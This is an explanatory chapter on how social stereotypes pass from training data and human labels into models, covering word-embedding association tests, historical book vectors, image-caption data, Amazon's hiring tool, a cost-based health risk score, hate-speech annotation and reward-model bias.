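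The vectors for "nurse" and "woman" are similar because both words often appear near "she", even if they never appear in the same sentence. Without four of the passages where "nurse" appears near "she", the counts for "nurse" would be 2, 2 and 9, and its cosine with both "woman" and "man" would be 0.73. The association depends on those four passages, even though their writers may have had no opinion about who should be a nurse.

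Counting which words appear near each other ignores grammar. *Sexist textbooks*, an automated analysis of 1,255 books from 34 countries, gives the example "he went to the doctor", where "he" counts as a male word near "doctor" although the doctor may be a woman. Word vectors have the same problem. "She" may appear near "surgeon" because a woman was operating or because she was the patient.

Practical methods compress the counts. One of the best known, GloVe, gives each word a few hundred numbers and adjusts them until, for every pair of words i and j that occur together,

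wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

Here Xᵢⱼ is how often the two words occur near each other, wᵢ is the vector for the first word, and uⱼ is a second vector that describes the other word as a neighbour. The numbers bᵢ and cⱼ allow for some words being more common than others. Each vector has only a few hundred numbers, too few to store a separate count for each of a million possible neighbours, so the method has to give similar vectors to words with similar neighbours. This makes word vectors useful in search engines and translation, but it also means the vector for "nurse" ends up near the one for "woman".

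### A test borrowed from psychology

Psychologists look for similar associations in people with the Implicit Association Test, which Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. People sort words into groups as fast as they can. In one round, they give one response to flowers and pleasant words and another to insects and unpleasant words. A second round reverses the pairings. Most people are faster in the first round, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a measure of how closely the ideas are linked in memory.

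Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), replaced reaction times with cosines. Their Word Embedding Association Test ("embedding" is another name for a word vector) uses two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The association of a single target word w is

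s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) over A − mean cos(w, b) over B

If A is just "woman" and B is just "man", the score for "nurse" in the table above is 28 / 121, or 0.23, and the score for "surgeon" is −0.23. The test then compares the two sets of targets:

effect size = (mean s over X − mean s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the target words

The largest possible value is 2. To check whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the target words into two new groups of equal size and see how often the new groups differ by more than the original groups. Sixteen target words can be divided in 12,870 ways. If very few of these produce a larger difference than the original grouping, the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

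Caliskan and colleagues used ready-made GloVe vectors, trained on 840 billion words of web text. They took their word lists from the psychological studies, so they couldn't pick words to get the result they expected.

| Association tested | Effect size, people | Effect size, word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments with pleasant words, weapons with unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
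| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics with male words, arts with female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science with male words, arts with female | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental illness with temporary, physical illness with permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young people's names with pleasant words, old people's with unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

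All eight associations appeared in the vectors, and the researchers got similar results with vectors made from Google News by a different method, word2vec. They also tested the names from an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers. Applicants with white-sounding names were 50 per cent more likely to get an interview than applicants with Black-sounding names. In the vectors, the white-sounding names were closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the list of pleasant words. This is consistent with the idea that the employers had absorbed associations from ordinary language, but doesn't prove it, because pleasantness is only a stand-in for a decision to interview someone.

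The two columns of the table aren't comparable, because the human figures describe variation between people's reaction times, while the others describe variation between words. The 1.81 for careers therefore doesn't mean that web text is more sexist than the people who took the test. Effect size is also a poor measure of how large an association is, because it divides the difference between the two sets' average scores by the spread of all the words' scores. With "nurse" and "surgeon" as the only targets, it would be 2 even if their scores were 0.001 and −0.001.

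The test uses the same arithmetic to find a preference for flowers and a preference for white names, and the two effect sizes are nearly equal. Caliskan and colleagues use "bias" to mean any prior information that a learner relies on, which is close to Mitchell's sense. They call a bias "stereotyped" if it comes from parts of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, so identifying a stereotyped bias requires knowledge from outside the text.

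An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), describes how such an association could do damage. A program that rated film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word's vector is would give the same sentence a lower score if it mentioned an actor with an African American name. This would happen even if the program had no rule about race and none of its training labels mentioned race.

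### Stereotype or fact?

A defender of word vectors could say that they merely describe the world, since most nurses are women. To test this, Caliskan and colleagues calculated how strongly the vectors for 50 occupations leaned towards female words and compared this with the percentage of American workers in each occupation who were women in 2015. The correlation was 0.90. For first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Taylor, the correlation with the share of women among people with the name was 0.84.

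Much of what looks like a stereotype in the vectors therefore follows real differences in who does which job. But a correlation doesn't show that the vectors represent the size of those differences accurately. Suppose women make up 40, 50 and 60 per cent of three occupations, and a biased observer believes the figures are 20, 50 and 80 per cent. The correlation between the observer's beliefs and the facts is 1, even though the observer has tripled the gap between the first and last occupations. The vectors' scores have no natural unit, so this comparison can't reveal that kind of exaggeration.

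The list of occupations also matters. Most official job titles have several words, but the vectors cover only single words, so Caliskan and colleagues shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and left out titles they couldn't shorten. *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) used a different measure and the Google News vectors. Women's share of an occupation accounted for about half of the variation in those vectors (r² = 0.499), compared with 0.81 (0.90 squared) for Caliskan and colleagues.

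Bryson (2017), one of the three researchers behind the test, wrote a blog post replying to someone who had told her that the researchers had "just proved prejudices are true". She answered that some biases reflect some aspects of historic reality and that others are simply false. For instance, people find it easier to associate good with the right hand and bad with the left, though for centuries hardly anyone in Europe has believed that the left side of the body is bad. She also mentions that Korean Americans and Japanese Americans each associated the other group's names with unpleasant words. The two groups can't both be right about who is unpleasant, and familiarity explains the results better.

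Bryson also suggests that stereotypes may be the regularities in the world that a society has decided to change. This fits nursing, which has a real gender imbalance that many people would like to reduce, but not her own example of left hands. Nor does it fit the association between African American names and unpleasant words, because no statistic about people called Jamal corresponds to "unpleasant". The vectors contain both sorts of association, and nothing in them indicates which is which.

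Even for jobs, the vectors may match people's beliefs more closely than the facts. In a preprint of their study, Garg and colleagues (2017) compared the vectors with the actual share of women in each occupation and with ratings of how stereotypically male or female the occupation was. They collected the ratings through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Taken separately, the ratings accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in the vectors and the share of women for 41 per cent. When the researchers used both together, the ratings still helped to predict the vectors, but the share of women no longer added anything detectable. If people thought of a job as more female than its workforce was, the vectors also tended to associate it more with women.

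This is good evidence that text carries beliefs as well as facts, though it doesn't show that facts have no influence. The two predictors overlap heavily, because people's beliefs about jobs depend partly on who does them. The raters' scores also have an advantage because the raters judged words, which are closer to what a vector represents than census categories are.

### A century of books

If stereotypes come from the text rather than the method, the same method should produce different associations when the text changes. Garg and colleagues tested this with nine sets of word vectors, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, based on books and other American English texts. They measured how much closer the vectors for occupations and adjectives were to those for words describing one group than to those for words describing another.

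From the 1950s to the 1990s, the vectors for occupations moved steadily away from words for men as more women entered those occupations. Within any one decade, the vectors matched census figures less closely than in modern news text, and in the weakest case women's share of an occupation accounted for only 12 per cent of the variation. The published study also found that in every decade an occupation with equal numbers of men and women was closer to words for men, although a pure record of the workforce would have put it midway between words for men and words for women. The preprint had placed such occupations close to the midpoint, so this result seems to depend on how one sets up the comparison.

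The adjectives closest to women also changed, from words such as "charming", "placid" and "delicate" in the 1910s to words such as "maternal", "caring" and "emotional" in the 1990s. Words about intelligence moved closer to women, especially after the 1960s, while words about physical appearance showed no clear change. The overall pattern changed most sharply between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement.

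The researchers used 20 surnames, mostly Chinese, to represent Asian Americans. In 1910 the adjectives closest to these names included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990 they included "passive", "complacent" and "sensitive", which are quite different stereotypes. The researchers couldn't do the same for Black Americans, whose surnames overlap too much with those of white Americans. They also warn against reading much into the rank of any single word, because word vectors are noisy.

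The results suggest that a model's stereotypes depend on when people wrote its training text. A collection of old books would give a model associations that few people would now defend, and text from several decades would mix them with newer ones. The stereotypes also depend on where people wrote the text. The study *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* applied the association test to Wikipedia text in 82 languages and web text in 75. The researchers translated the English word lists, and the translations may have different connotations, so differences between any two languages are less certain than the general finding that the stereotypes aren't limited to English.

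### Tracing a stereotype to particular articles

The evidence so far is all correlation. To test more directly whether a text causes an association, researchers can remove the text, retrain the vectors and see whether the association weakens. Doing this for each article in a large newspaper archive would mean training more than a million sets of vectors. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues found a way to estimate the result without retraining.

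An article's contribution is the association score with the article in the collection minus the score without it. GloVe works from a table of how often words occur together, and each article adds its counts to that table, so removing an article means subtracting its counts. An influence function, a standard mathematical tool, then estimates how far each word's vector would move. The calculation can ignore words outside the association test because they don't affect the score.

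Their main collection had about 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. In the vectors trained on it, science words were more closely associated with male words and arts words with female ones, with an effect size of 1.14. The researchers estimated each article's contribution to this bias, removed sets of 100 to 10,000 of the most influential articles, and retrained five times on what was left. They did the same with smaller sets from Simple English Wikipedia. Across all their tests, the estimates accounted for at least 98.5 per cent of the variation in the actual changes.

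When they removed the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, 0.7 per cent of the archive, the effect size in word2vec vectors fell from 1.35 to 0.11. They had chosen the articles for their effect on GloVe, so the result didn't depend on one method of making vectors. Removing 10,000 articles at random made no significant difference. The vectors also did as well as before on analogy puzzles, a common test of quality ("London is to England as Paris is to what?").

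Many of the articles that strengthened the association were about male scientists, including several obituaries of astronomers and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men. These articles were presumably accurate. The archive reflects who became an astronomer in the twentieth century and whose deaths the newspaper's editors thought worth an obituary. An article about discrimination against women in science, headed "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", weakened the measured stereotype because it put words for women near words for science.

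The article that most weakened the stereotype was about the risks of hormone therapy, and several others were about oestrogen. These articles probably mention women mainly as patients and research subjects. The method can't distinguish a woman who does science from a woman whom scientists study, just as it can't tell whether the man in "he went to the doctor" is a doctor or a patient. Some influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words. They affected the result indirectly, through related words, in the same way that "nurse" and "woman" became similar in the made-up example.

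Removing 1,000 *New York Times* articles, 0.07 per cent of the corpus, was enough to reverse the effect size in the GloVe vectors. The researchers explain that rare words have unstable vectors, and that "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists. A few articles about astronomy could therefore shift the whole score. This reflects a weakness of the test as much as a fact about the newspaper, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the newspaper's sexism is concentrated in 10,000 articles. Somebody could also make a set of vectors look fair by removing a small number of well-chosen articles.

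The experiment still shows that, in this kind of model, the association between science and men came from the text, since it changed when the text changed and the method stayed the same. It also gives a reason to doubt the word "necessarily" in the title of the 2016 draft, which the three researchers removed for the published version, because a developer can weaken a particular association and still have vectors that work. It is much less clear whether anyone could do this for every association at once.

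### Pictures and their captions

Models that connect words with pictures can acquire stereotypes in a similar way. CLIP learns from captioned pictures, and training pulls the vector for each picture towards the vector for its caption. If most pictures with "nurse" in their captions show women, the vector for "nurse" will end up closer to the vectors for pictures of women. Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written requests, also learns from captioned pictures.

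Researchers used to compare the output of such models with job statistics because nobody had a record of who appeared in the training pictures. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides such a record for a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. One program located the people, and others labelled each person's apparent gender and ethnicity. After discarding figures too small to judge, the researchers had labels for almost 200 million people in 107 million pictures.

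Two human checkers never contradicted the program about whether a figure was a man or a woman, although they sometimes thought a figure was too unclear to label. Ethnicity was much harder to label. People often disagreed with each other, and the program disagreed with them about as often (agreement scores of 0.65 and 0.64, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). These labels describe how people look to others, which may differ from who they are.

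About 42 per cent of the figures were men and 35 per cent women, with the rest unclear or mixed. The researchers then selected captions containing any of 63 crime-related words. Men appeared with these captions 57 per cent more often than their share of the collection would suggest, Black people 51 per cent more often, and people who looked Middle Eastern 206 per cent more often, or about three times the expected rate. White and East Asian people appeared 22 per cent less often. These captions might describe a victim, a police officer or an actor in a crime film, so the percentages don't show how often a caption presented the person as a criminal. CLIP can't distinguish these cases either, and it can form the association whatever the caption meant.

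To see how much of this passes into models, Girrbach and colleagues took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions that contained it and calculated the share of their pictures that showed women, leaving out pictures that showed both sexes. They then measured how strongly CLIP associated the word with pictures of women, using a formula much like the association test. They also had Stable Diffusion generate 742,000 pictures of these kinds of people and counted how many showed women for each kind.

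| Model | Test pictures | Correlation with the training data | Share of variation accounted for (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | From LAION-400M | 0.84 | 71% |
| CLIP | From two other collections | 0.75 and 0.80 | 57% and 64% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 | Generated by the model | 0.80 | 64% and 63% |

Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by saying that co-occurrence in the data predicts 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in these models. This figure is an R², which measures how well a straight line predicts the differences between words, not how much of the bias the data caused. Suppose women appear in 60 per cent of the training pictures for "baker", 40 per cent for "lawyer" and 10 per cent for "plumber", and a model draws women 50, 30 and 0 per cent of the time. The line fits perfectly, so R² is 100 per cent, even though the model has added bias by drawing women less often in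 every job than they appear in the training pictures.

The remaining 30 to 40 per cent could have several sources. Words affect each other indirectly, as in Brunet's newspaper articles, and a simple count of captions misses this. Training may also exaggerate some patterns. Using a curved line improved the fit by only one to three percentage points, so the shape of the relationship explains little of the remainder. The Stable Diffusion figures also rely on substitute data, because those models learned from parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B, which the researchers expected to be similar.

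Unlike Brunet and colleagues, Girrbach and colleagues didn't change the data and retrain, so some other factor could in principle explain both the captions and the models' output. But it is hard to think of one for a model that learned from these captions or very similar ones, especially since the relationship held for 12 versions of CLIP. For gender, the study is strong evidence that the pictures people post and the captions they write are the main source of the differences. The study had too few examples of people who weren't white to support a conclusion about ethnicity.

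### Predicting the next word

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. During training it gives a probability to every possible next word, and the training program adjusts the model to make the word that the writer actually used more likely. Suppose that in 100 passages beginning "the nurse said that", the next word is "she" in 80 and "he" in 20. The usual penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the model gives "she" a probability of q and "he" the rest, the average penalty is

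−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest, at 0.50, when q is 0.8. A model that gave "she" and "he" equal chances would have a penalty of 0.69, so training would move it away from equal chances and toward 0.8. As with the hiring classifier, the model that best matches the record repeats its pattern. A program that always chose the more likely word would write "she" every time, which exaggerates the pattern.

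Real language models generalise from similar passages rather than keeping a separate tally for each phrase, so sentences about midwives and carers may affect what a model writes about nurses. They also use much more context than word vectors do. GloVe has one vector for "nurse" wherever the word appears, but a language model can use the fact that the nurse was called David two sentences earlier. The stereotype matters most when the text doesn't indicate the nurse's gender.

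Many tests find stereotypes in a model's output without showing whether they came from its training data. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) had 22 language models complete neutral sentences about 40 occupations and recorded whether they used "he", "she" or "they". The models tended to choose the pronoun that matched the stereotype of the job, and they seldom used "they". The study attributes this to deep biases in the training data, which is plausible given how the models learn, but it measured only what the models wrote.

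Checking the explanation requires access to the training text, which most companies keep secret. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo 3 models and copies of each model from several points in training. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) uses these to compare the 7-billion-parameter model at four stages. The base model has only learned to predict text from a large general collection. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

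For 15 occupations, the researchers counted how often the example answers presented the person as male or female. Most of the occupations were predominantly male. Comparing these shares with the genders the model assigns before and after training on the examples can show whether they shifted its behaviour. A match measured only after this training would be weak evidence, because the base model may have already learned the same pattern from the general collection. Tracing what the base model learned would require counting in that collection too, which is far larger.

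### What would happen if the data changed?

In *Position*, a paper about how models develop during training, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) criticize this research more broadly as "largely diagnostic". They argue that researchers measure a finished model, find a stereotype and point to an imbalance in the data, but can't predict what a given change to the data would do. By contrast, they note, developers can forecast the overall accuracy of a language model's predictions fairly well from its size and the computing power they plan to use.

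Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as women really work in it. Nobody has worked out what share of the training pictures for each profession should show women. According to several studies, matching the real share isn't enough, and no current training method reliably gives the desired result.

A developer could use Girrbach and colleagues' straight line to estimate the share of training pictures that goes with a desired output, but the estimate would be rough. With an R² of 64 per cent, the typical error for a single word is 60 per cent as large as the spread between all the words (the square root of 1 − 0.64 is 0.6). The line also describes how words differ within one collection, so adding pictures of female plumbers would not necessarily move "plumber" along it. The new pictures might also change what the model learns about related trades.

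Brunet and colleagues' experiment is a better reply to the complaint, but still a partial one. They predicted the effect of removing particular articles, and the results after retraining matched almost exactly. They could also choose the articles whose removal would reduce the association most. But their method assumes that the change to the collection is small, and it underestimated the change in the association when the association reversed direction. It also predicts only the score on one test of a few dozen words, not how a product built on the vectors would treat people.

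It is also hard to extend to language models. GloVe's table of counts is the same whatever order the program reads the articles in. But a language model learns from its text in sequence, and Biderman and colleagues note that later text has more influence on the result. The question of which documents gave a model a stereotype therefore has at least two meanings, which researchers often confuse. It can mean what would happen if the developer shuffled the documents and trained again without some of them, or how each document affected this particular model, given the order used in training.

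Biderman and colleagues suggest Pythia, a family of language models designed for studying training, as a suitable starting point, and complain that research on gender bias has yet to build on it. With such models, a researcher could change how often "she" follows "nurse" in part of the training text, record a prediction of how this will affect the output, and then train the model to test the prediction.

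## How labels and past decisions pass on human judgements

Text can pass on stereotypes without anyone labelling it, but a classifier also learns from labels. These labels are often human judgements, or measurements that stand in for what the developer wants to know. As with the invented hiring record, a classifier can repeat a bias in its labels and still score well on the usual test.

### Amazon's hiring experiment

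In 2014 Amazon began building programs to find promising job applicants. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that a team created 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés that applicants, mostly men, had sent to the company over ten years. The tool gave each candidate one to five stars.

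By 2015 the company had realised that the tool treated men and women differently when it rated candidates for software and other technical jobs. The tool lowered the scores of résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and of graduates of two women's colleges. The models gave little weight to skills that most applicants listed, such as writing computer code. They favoured verbs that are more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

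Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral towards the terms it had found. Crawford writes that the biases remained afterwards, but Dastin's sources said only that there was no guarantee the programs would not find other ways to discriminate. Dastin's article doesn't make clear whether the models favoured verbs such as "executed" before the editing, after it or both. Either way, the verbs show how hard such editing is, because an engineer looking for signs of gender among 50,000 terms would soon find "women's" but might never suspect "executed".

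Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017 because executives had lost hope in the project. Besides showing gender bias, the models often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and their results were almost random.

Nearly all these details come from five people who spoke anonymously, and the detail about the verbs comes from only one of them. Dastin gives no figure for how much the word "women's" lowered a score. Amazon declined to comment on the tool's problems. It said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

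### What Amazon's programs may have learned

It is also unclear what the models learned to predict. Crawford writes that the résumés came from fellow employees and that the models picked up cues from successful applications. Dastin describes résumés submitted to the company, which would include those it rejected. This matters because a shortage of women among the applicants does not by itself explain the penalty.

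Suppose 1,000 men and 100 women apply to a company, and it hires one in ten of each. A program that learns to distinguish the 110 people hired from the 990 rejected gains nothing from the word "women's" on a résumé, because women were as likely as men to be hired. But a program that scores how closely a résumé resembles those of the 110 people hired would probably count the word against an applicant, because few if any of those résumés contain it. The ACLU's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* gives the second explanation, saying that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training set is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce.

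If Amazon's models learned from hiring decisions, the penalty suggests that recruiters had favoured men over women with similar résumés. But models that measured resemblance could have produced the same penalty even if the recruiters had been fair. Crawford calls the system an inadvertent "diagnostic tool" that revealed bias already present in the company. The system may well have reflected how few women worked there, but the published facts don't show how fairly recruiters had judged the women who applied.

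Ten more years of similar résumés would not have helped in either case. If the problem was resemblance, Amazon could have trained the models to distinguish successful applicants from unsuccessful ones, but if it was prejudiced decisions, the company needed a different label. Job performance is the obvious choice, although supervisors' ratings can also be prejudiced. A company could get performance records for people it would normally reject by giving trial jobs to a few applicants whom the program had scored poorly.

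### Predicting cost instead of illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified the top 3 per cent for the programme and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45 per cent.

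The software did not use race, but Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. Among patients who scored just high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia.

The researchers could find the cause because they had the software's inputs, its scores and, unusually, the label it had learned to predict. The label was the cost of each patient's care in the following year, which was an imperfect stand-in for need. Sicker patients generally cost more, but Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

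The software predicted its label, cost, accurately, and this made it unfair about illness. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, average costs in the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked the predictions against the costs would have found little difference between the groups.

Several things could explain the lower spending. All the patients had insurance, but poorer people may still find it hard to travel to a clinic or to get time away from work and children. Some Black patients distrust the health system. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite research showing that doctors perceive Black patients differently, for example in how well they tolerate pain, so stereotypes may have affected the bills. But the software would have learned the same pattern if transport problems alone had reduced the bills by the same amount.

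The software rated Black patients as healthier than they were, which doesn't match an obvious stereotype either. On average, they had more chronic illnesses than white patients (1.9 compared with 1.2). Their average costs were also higher, but not by enough to reflect how much sicker they were.

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

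Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, which is not detectably different. Having a person make the final decision is therefore a weak safeguard if that person mainly sees patients the software ranked highly.

### Changing the label

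Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three programs on the hospital's data, again leaving out race and changing only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic illnesses would be active that year. They compared the 3 per cent of patients each program scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
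|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7 per cent. The patients selected this way accounted for more of the illness but less of the cost. The share was still well below the 46.5 per cent in the simulation, partly because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which can't be known in advance.

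The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of almost 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients with the same scores. More data of the same kind would only have made the software better at predicting cost. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same patients, inputs and training method but replaced the label with one that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

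Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that such biases are fixable. This one was, because the records contained a better measure of what the hospital wanted to know. But that measure counts only the illnesses that doctors have diagnosed, and people who see doctors less often probably have more undiagnosed ones. If so, the new label still understates how much help Black patients need.

### Annotators and African American English

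For some tasks, such as detecting abusive language, no measurement like a blood test exists, so developers pay people, called annotators, to read examples and label them. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They used a program to estimate from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people.

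This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second. Annotators who don't know a dialect can mistake ordinary expressions for insults, and programs trained on their labels can then make the same mistake. Perspective, a tool from Google's parent company, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95 per cent and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6 per cent, although speakers of the dialect understand the first sentence as harmless.

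The annotators may not be the only cause of the correlation. The first collection contains tweets found by searching for words from a database of hate speech, and some of those words insult a group only when outsiders use them. The search could therefore have picked up an unusual sample of tweets in the dialect before anyone labelled them.

A classifier trained on the first collection wrongly marked 46.3 per cent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of those in English more typical of white Americans. Tweets counted as inoffensive if the annotators had not labelled them "offensive", so these figures leave out any harmless tweets that the annotators had wrongly labelled offensive.

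The classifier's accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94.3 per cent compared with 87.5 per cent. This is probably because so many of those tweets were labelled "offensive" that a classifier that overused the label was still usually right. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for people who use the dialect.

The researchers also ran the classifier on 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race. It was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if the writer was African American. Treating this as bias requires assuming that neither group's tweets are more offensive on average, an assumption Sap and colleagues state. The problem extends beyond their two collections. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five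 sets of labelled tweets and found systematic racial bias in all of them. Davidson and Weber had helped to make the smaller of the two collections that Sap's team examined.

### Would more annotators help?

Both collections already had several annotators for each tweet. Adding more annotators would correct individual mistakes, but not a misunderstanding that most annotators share, just as a majority vote among classifiers could not help Ann.

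Sap and colleagues tried giving annotators more information instead. They took 1,351 tweets and collected five judgements of each from three separate sets of workers. One set saw only the tweet. Another also saw the estimated dialect, with instructions to consider what it suggested about the writer's race. The third had instructions to consider the writer's likely race directly. The results for tweets in African American English were:

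| What annotators saw | Offensive to the annotator | Could offend someone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Tweet and dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Tweet and likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

The wording of the question made an even bigger difference than the extra information. The same annotators will label many more of the same tweets "offensive" when a developer asks whether a tweet could offend anyone than when the developer asks whether it offends them personally.

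The experiment shows that information about the writer changes the labels, but not that the new labels are right. Some annotators may have given milder answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three-quarters of them were white, so the experiment also can't show how well speakers of the dialect would do. Recruiting those speakers seems the most direct remedy, because they could tell an insult from a greeting without guessing the writer's race.

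### From ratings to reward models

Human judgements also help to train chatbots. Developers show raters two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such choices as labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers the first answer is

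e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. If the scores are 3 and 2, the probability is 73 per cent. It would be the same for scores of 11 and 10, because only the difference counts.

The reward model gives each answer one score, whoever the rater is. Suppose 80 of 100 raters belong to one group and 20 to another, and that answer A is preferred by 80 per cent of the first group but only 20 per cent of the second. In total, 64 + 4 = 68 raters prefer A, so the model learns to score it higher. With ten times as many raters in the same proportions, 68 per cent would still prefer A. Giving the groups equal weight would produce a tie, but a single score would then represent neither group's view. The developer could instead train a separate reward model for each group, which requires knowing which group each rater belongs to.

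Reward models can have the same bias that Sap's team found in abuse detectors. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 popular reward models on matching texts in White Mainstream English and African American Language (also called African American English), and reported a bias against the African American Language texts. A chatbot trained on these models' scores could learn to avoid a dialect that some of its users prefer.

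### Whose opinions reward models favour

In *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), Elle tested how closely seven openly available reward models match Americans' answers to opinion surveys. She had each model score every possible answer to each question and converted the scores into percentages. She then compared the percentages with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, defined by traits such as age, income and religion.

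How well a model matched people depended mostly on the model, but the models' rankings of the groups were broadly similar, with an average correlation of 0.67. They matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. A model whose scores are all close together will give nearly equal percentages to every answer, which would match any group whose members disagree a lot, so these results don't show that people from the best-matched groups supplied the ratings.

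Elle also tried to bring the scores closer to a group's opinions by adding a description to the prompt, such as a statement that the speaker was born female. This hardly helped, and most models matched the groups better without the description. A developer who wants the scores to reflect other opinions probably has to change the ratings.

The seven models also differed in how they handled stereotypes. One test describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing after a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. Unless the text adds that one of them confessed, the right answer is that nobody can tell. Beaver never gave its highest score to this kind of "can't tell" answer in the test, while Pythia 1B tended to choose it. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so the results don't cover the newest models.

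### Stereotypes that cancel out

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 16 dedicated reward models and 11 language models trained directly on preferences. One test gives a short context, such as a sentence saying that a man is an Arab, and two possible continuations. In this example, one calls him a pacifist and the other says he is probably a terrorist.

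The leading reward models tended to favour stereotypes about gender and occupation but to avoid those about race and religion. Skywork-8B, for example, scored the stereotypical sentence higher in 64 per cent of the gender pairs and 58 per cent of the occupation pairs, but in only 43 per cent of the race pairs and 40 per cent of the religion pairs. Its overall figure of 51 per cent looks almost neutral. The religion figure is uncertain because there were only 78 pairs. The evidence for the gender pattern is stronger, since 12 of the 16 reward models significantly favoured the stereotype and none significantly favoured its opposite.

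A second test used sentences about people at work that differed only in the pronoun. ArmoRM-8B scored the "he" and "she" versions about equally, but in the first test it favoured gender stereotypes more strongly than the other four models studied closely. A model can therefore seem unbiased on one test and favour stereotypes on another. Models that scored higher on RewardBench, the standard test for reward models, tended to be better at avoiding racial and religious stereotypes, but not gender stereotypes.

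Some biases in a reward model's scores affect the finished chatbot more than others. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gave a reward model the same answer under prompts that differed only in a person's race or sex. The model scored the answer about 0.24 higher on average, on its own scale, when the prompt specified a white or male person. A common training method compares only answers to the same prompt, so adding 0.24 to all their scores does not affect the training.

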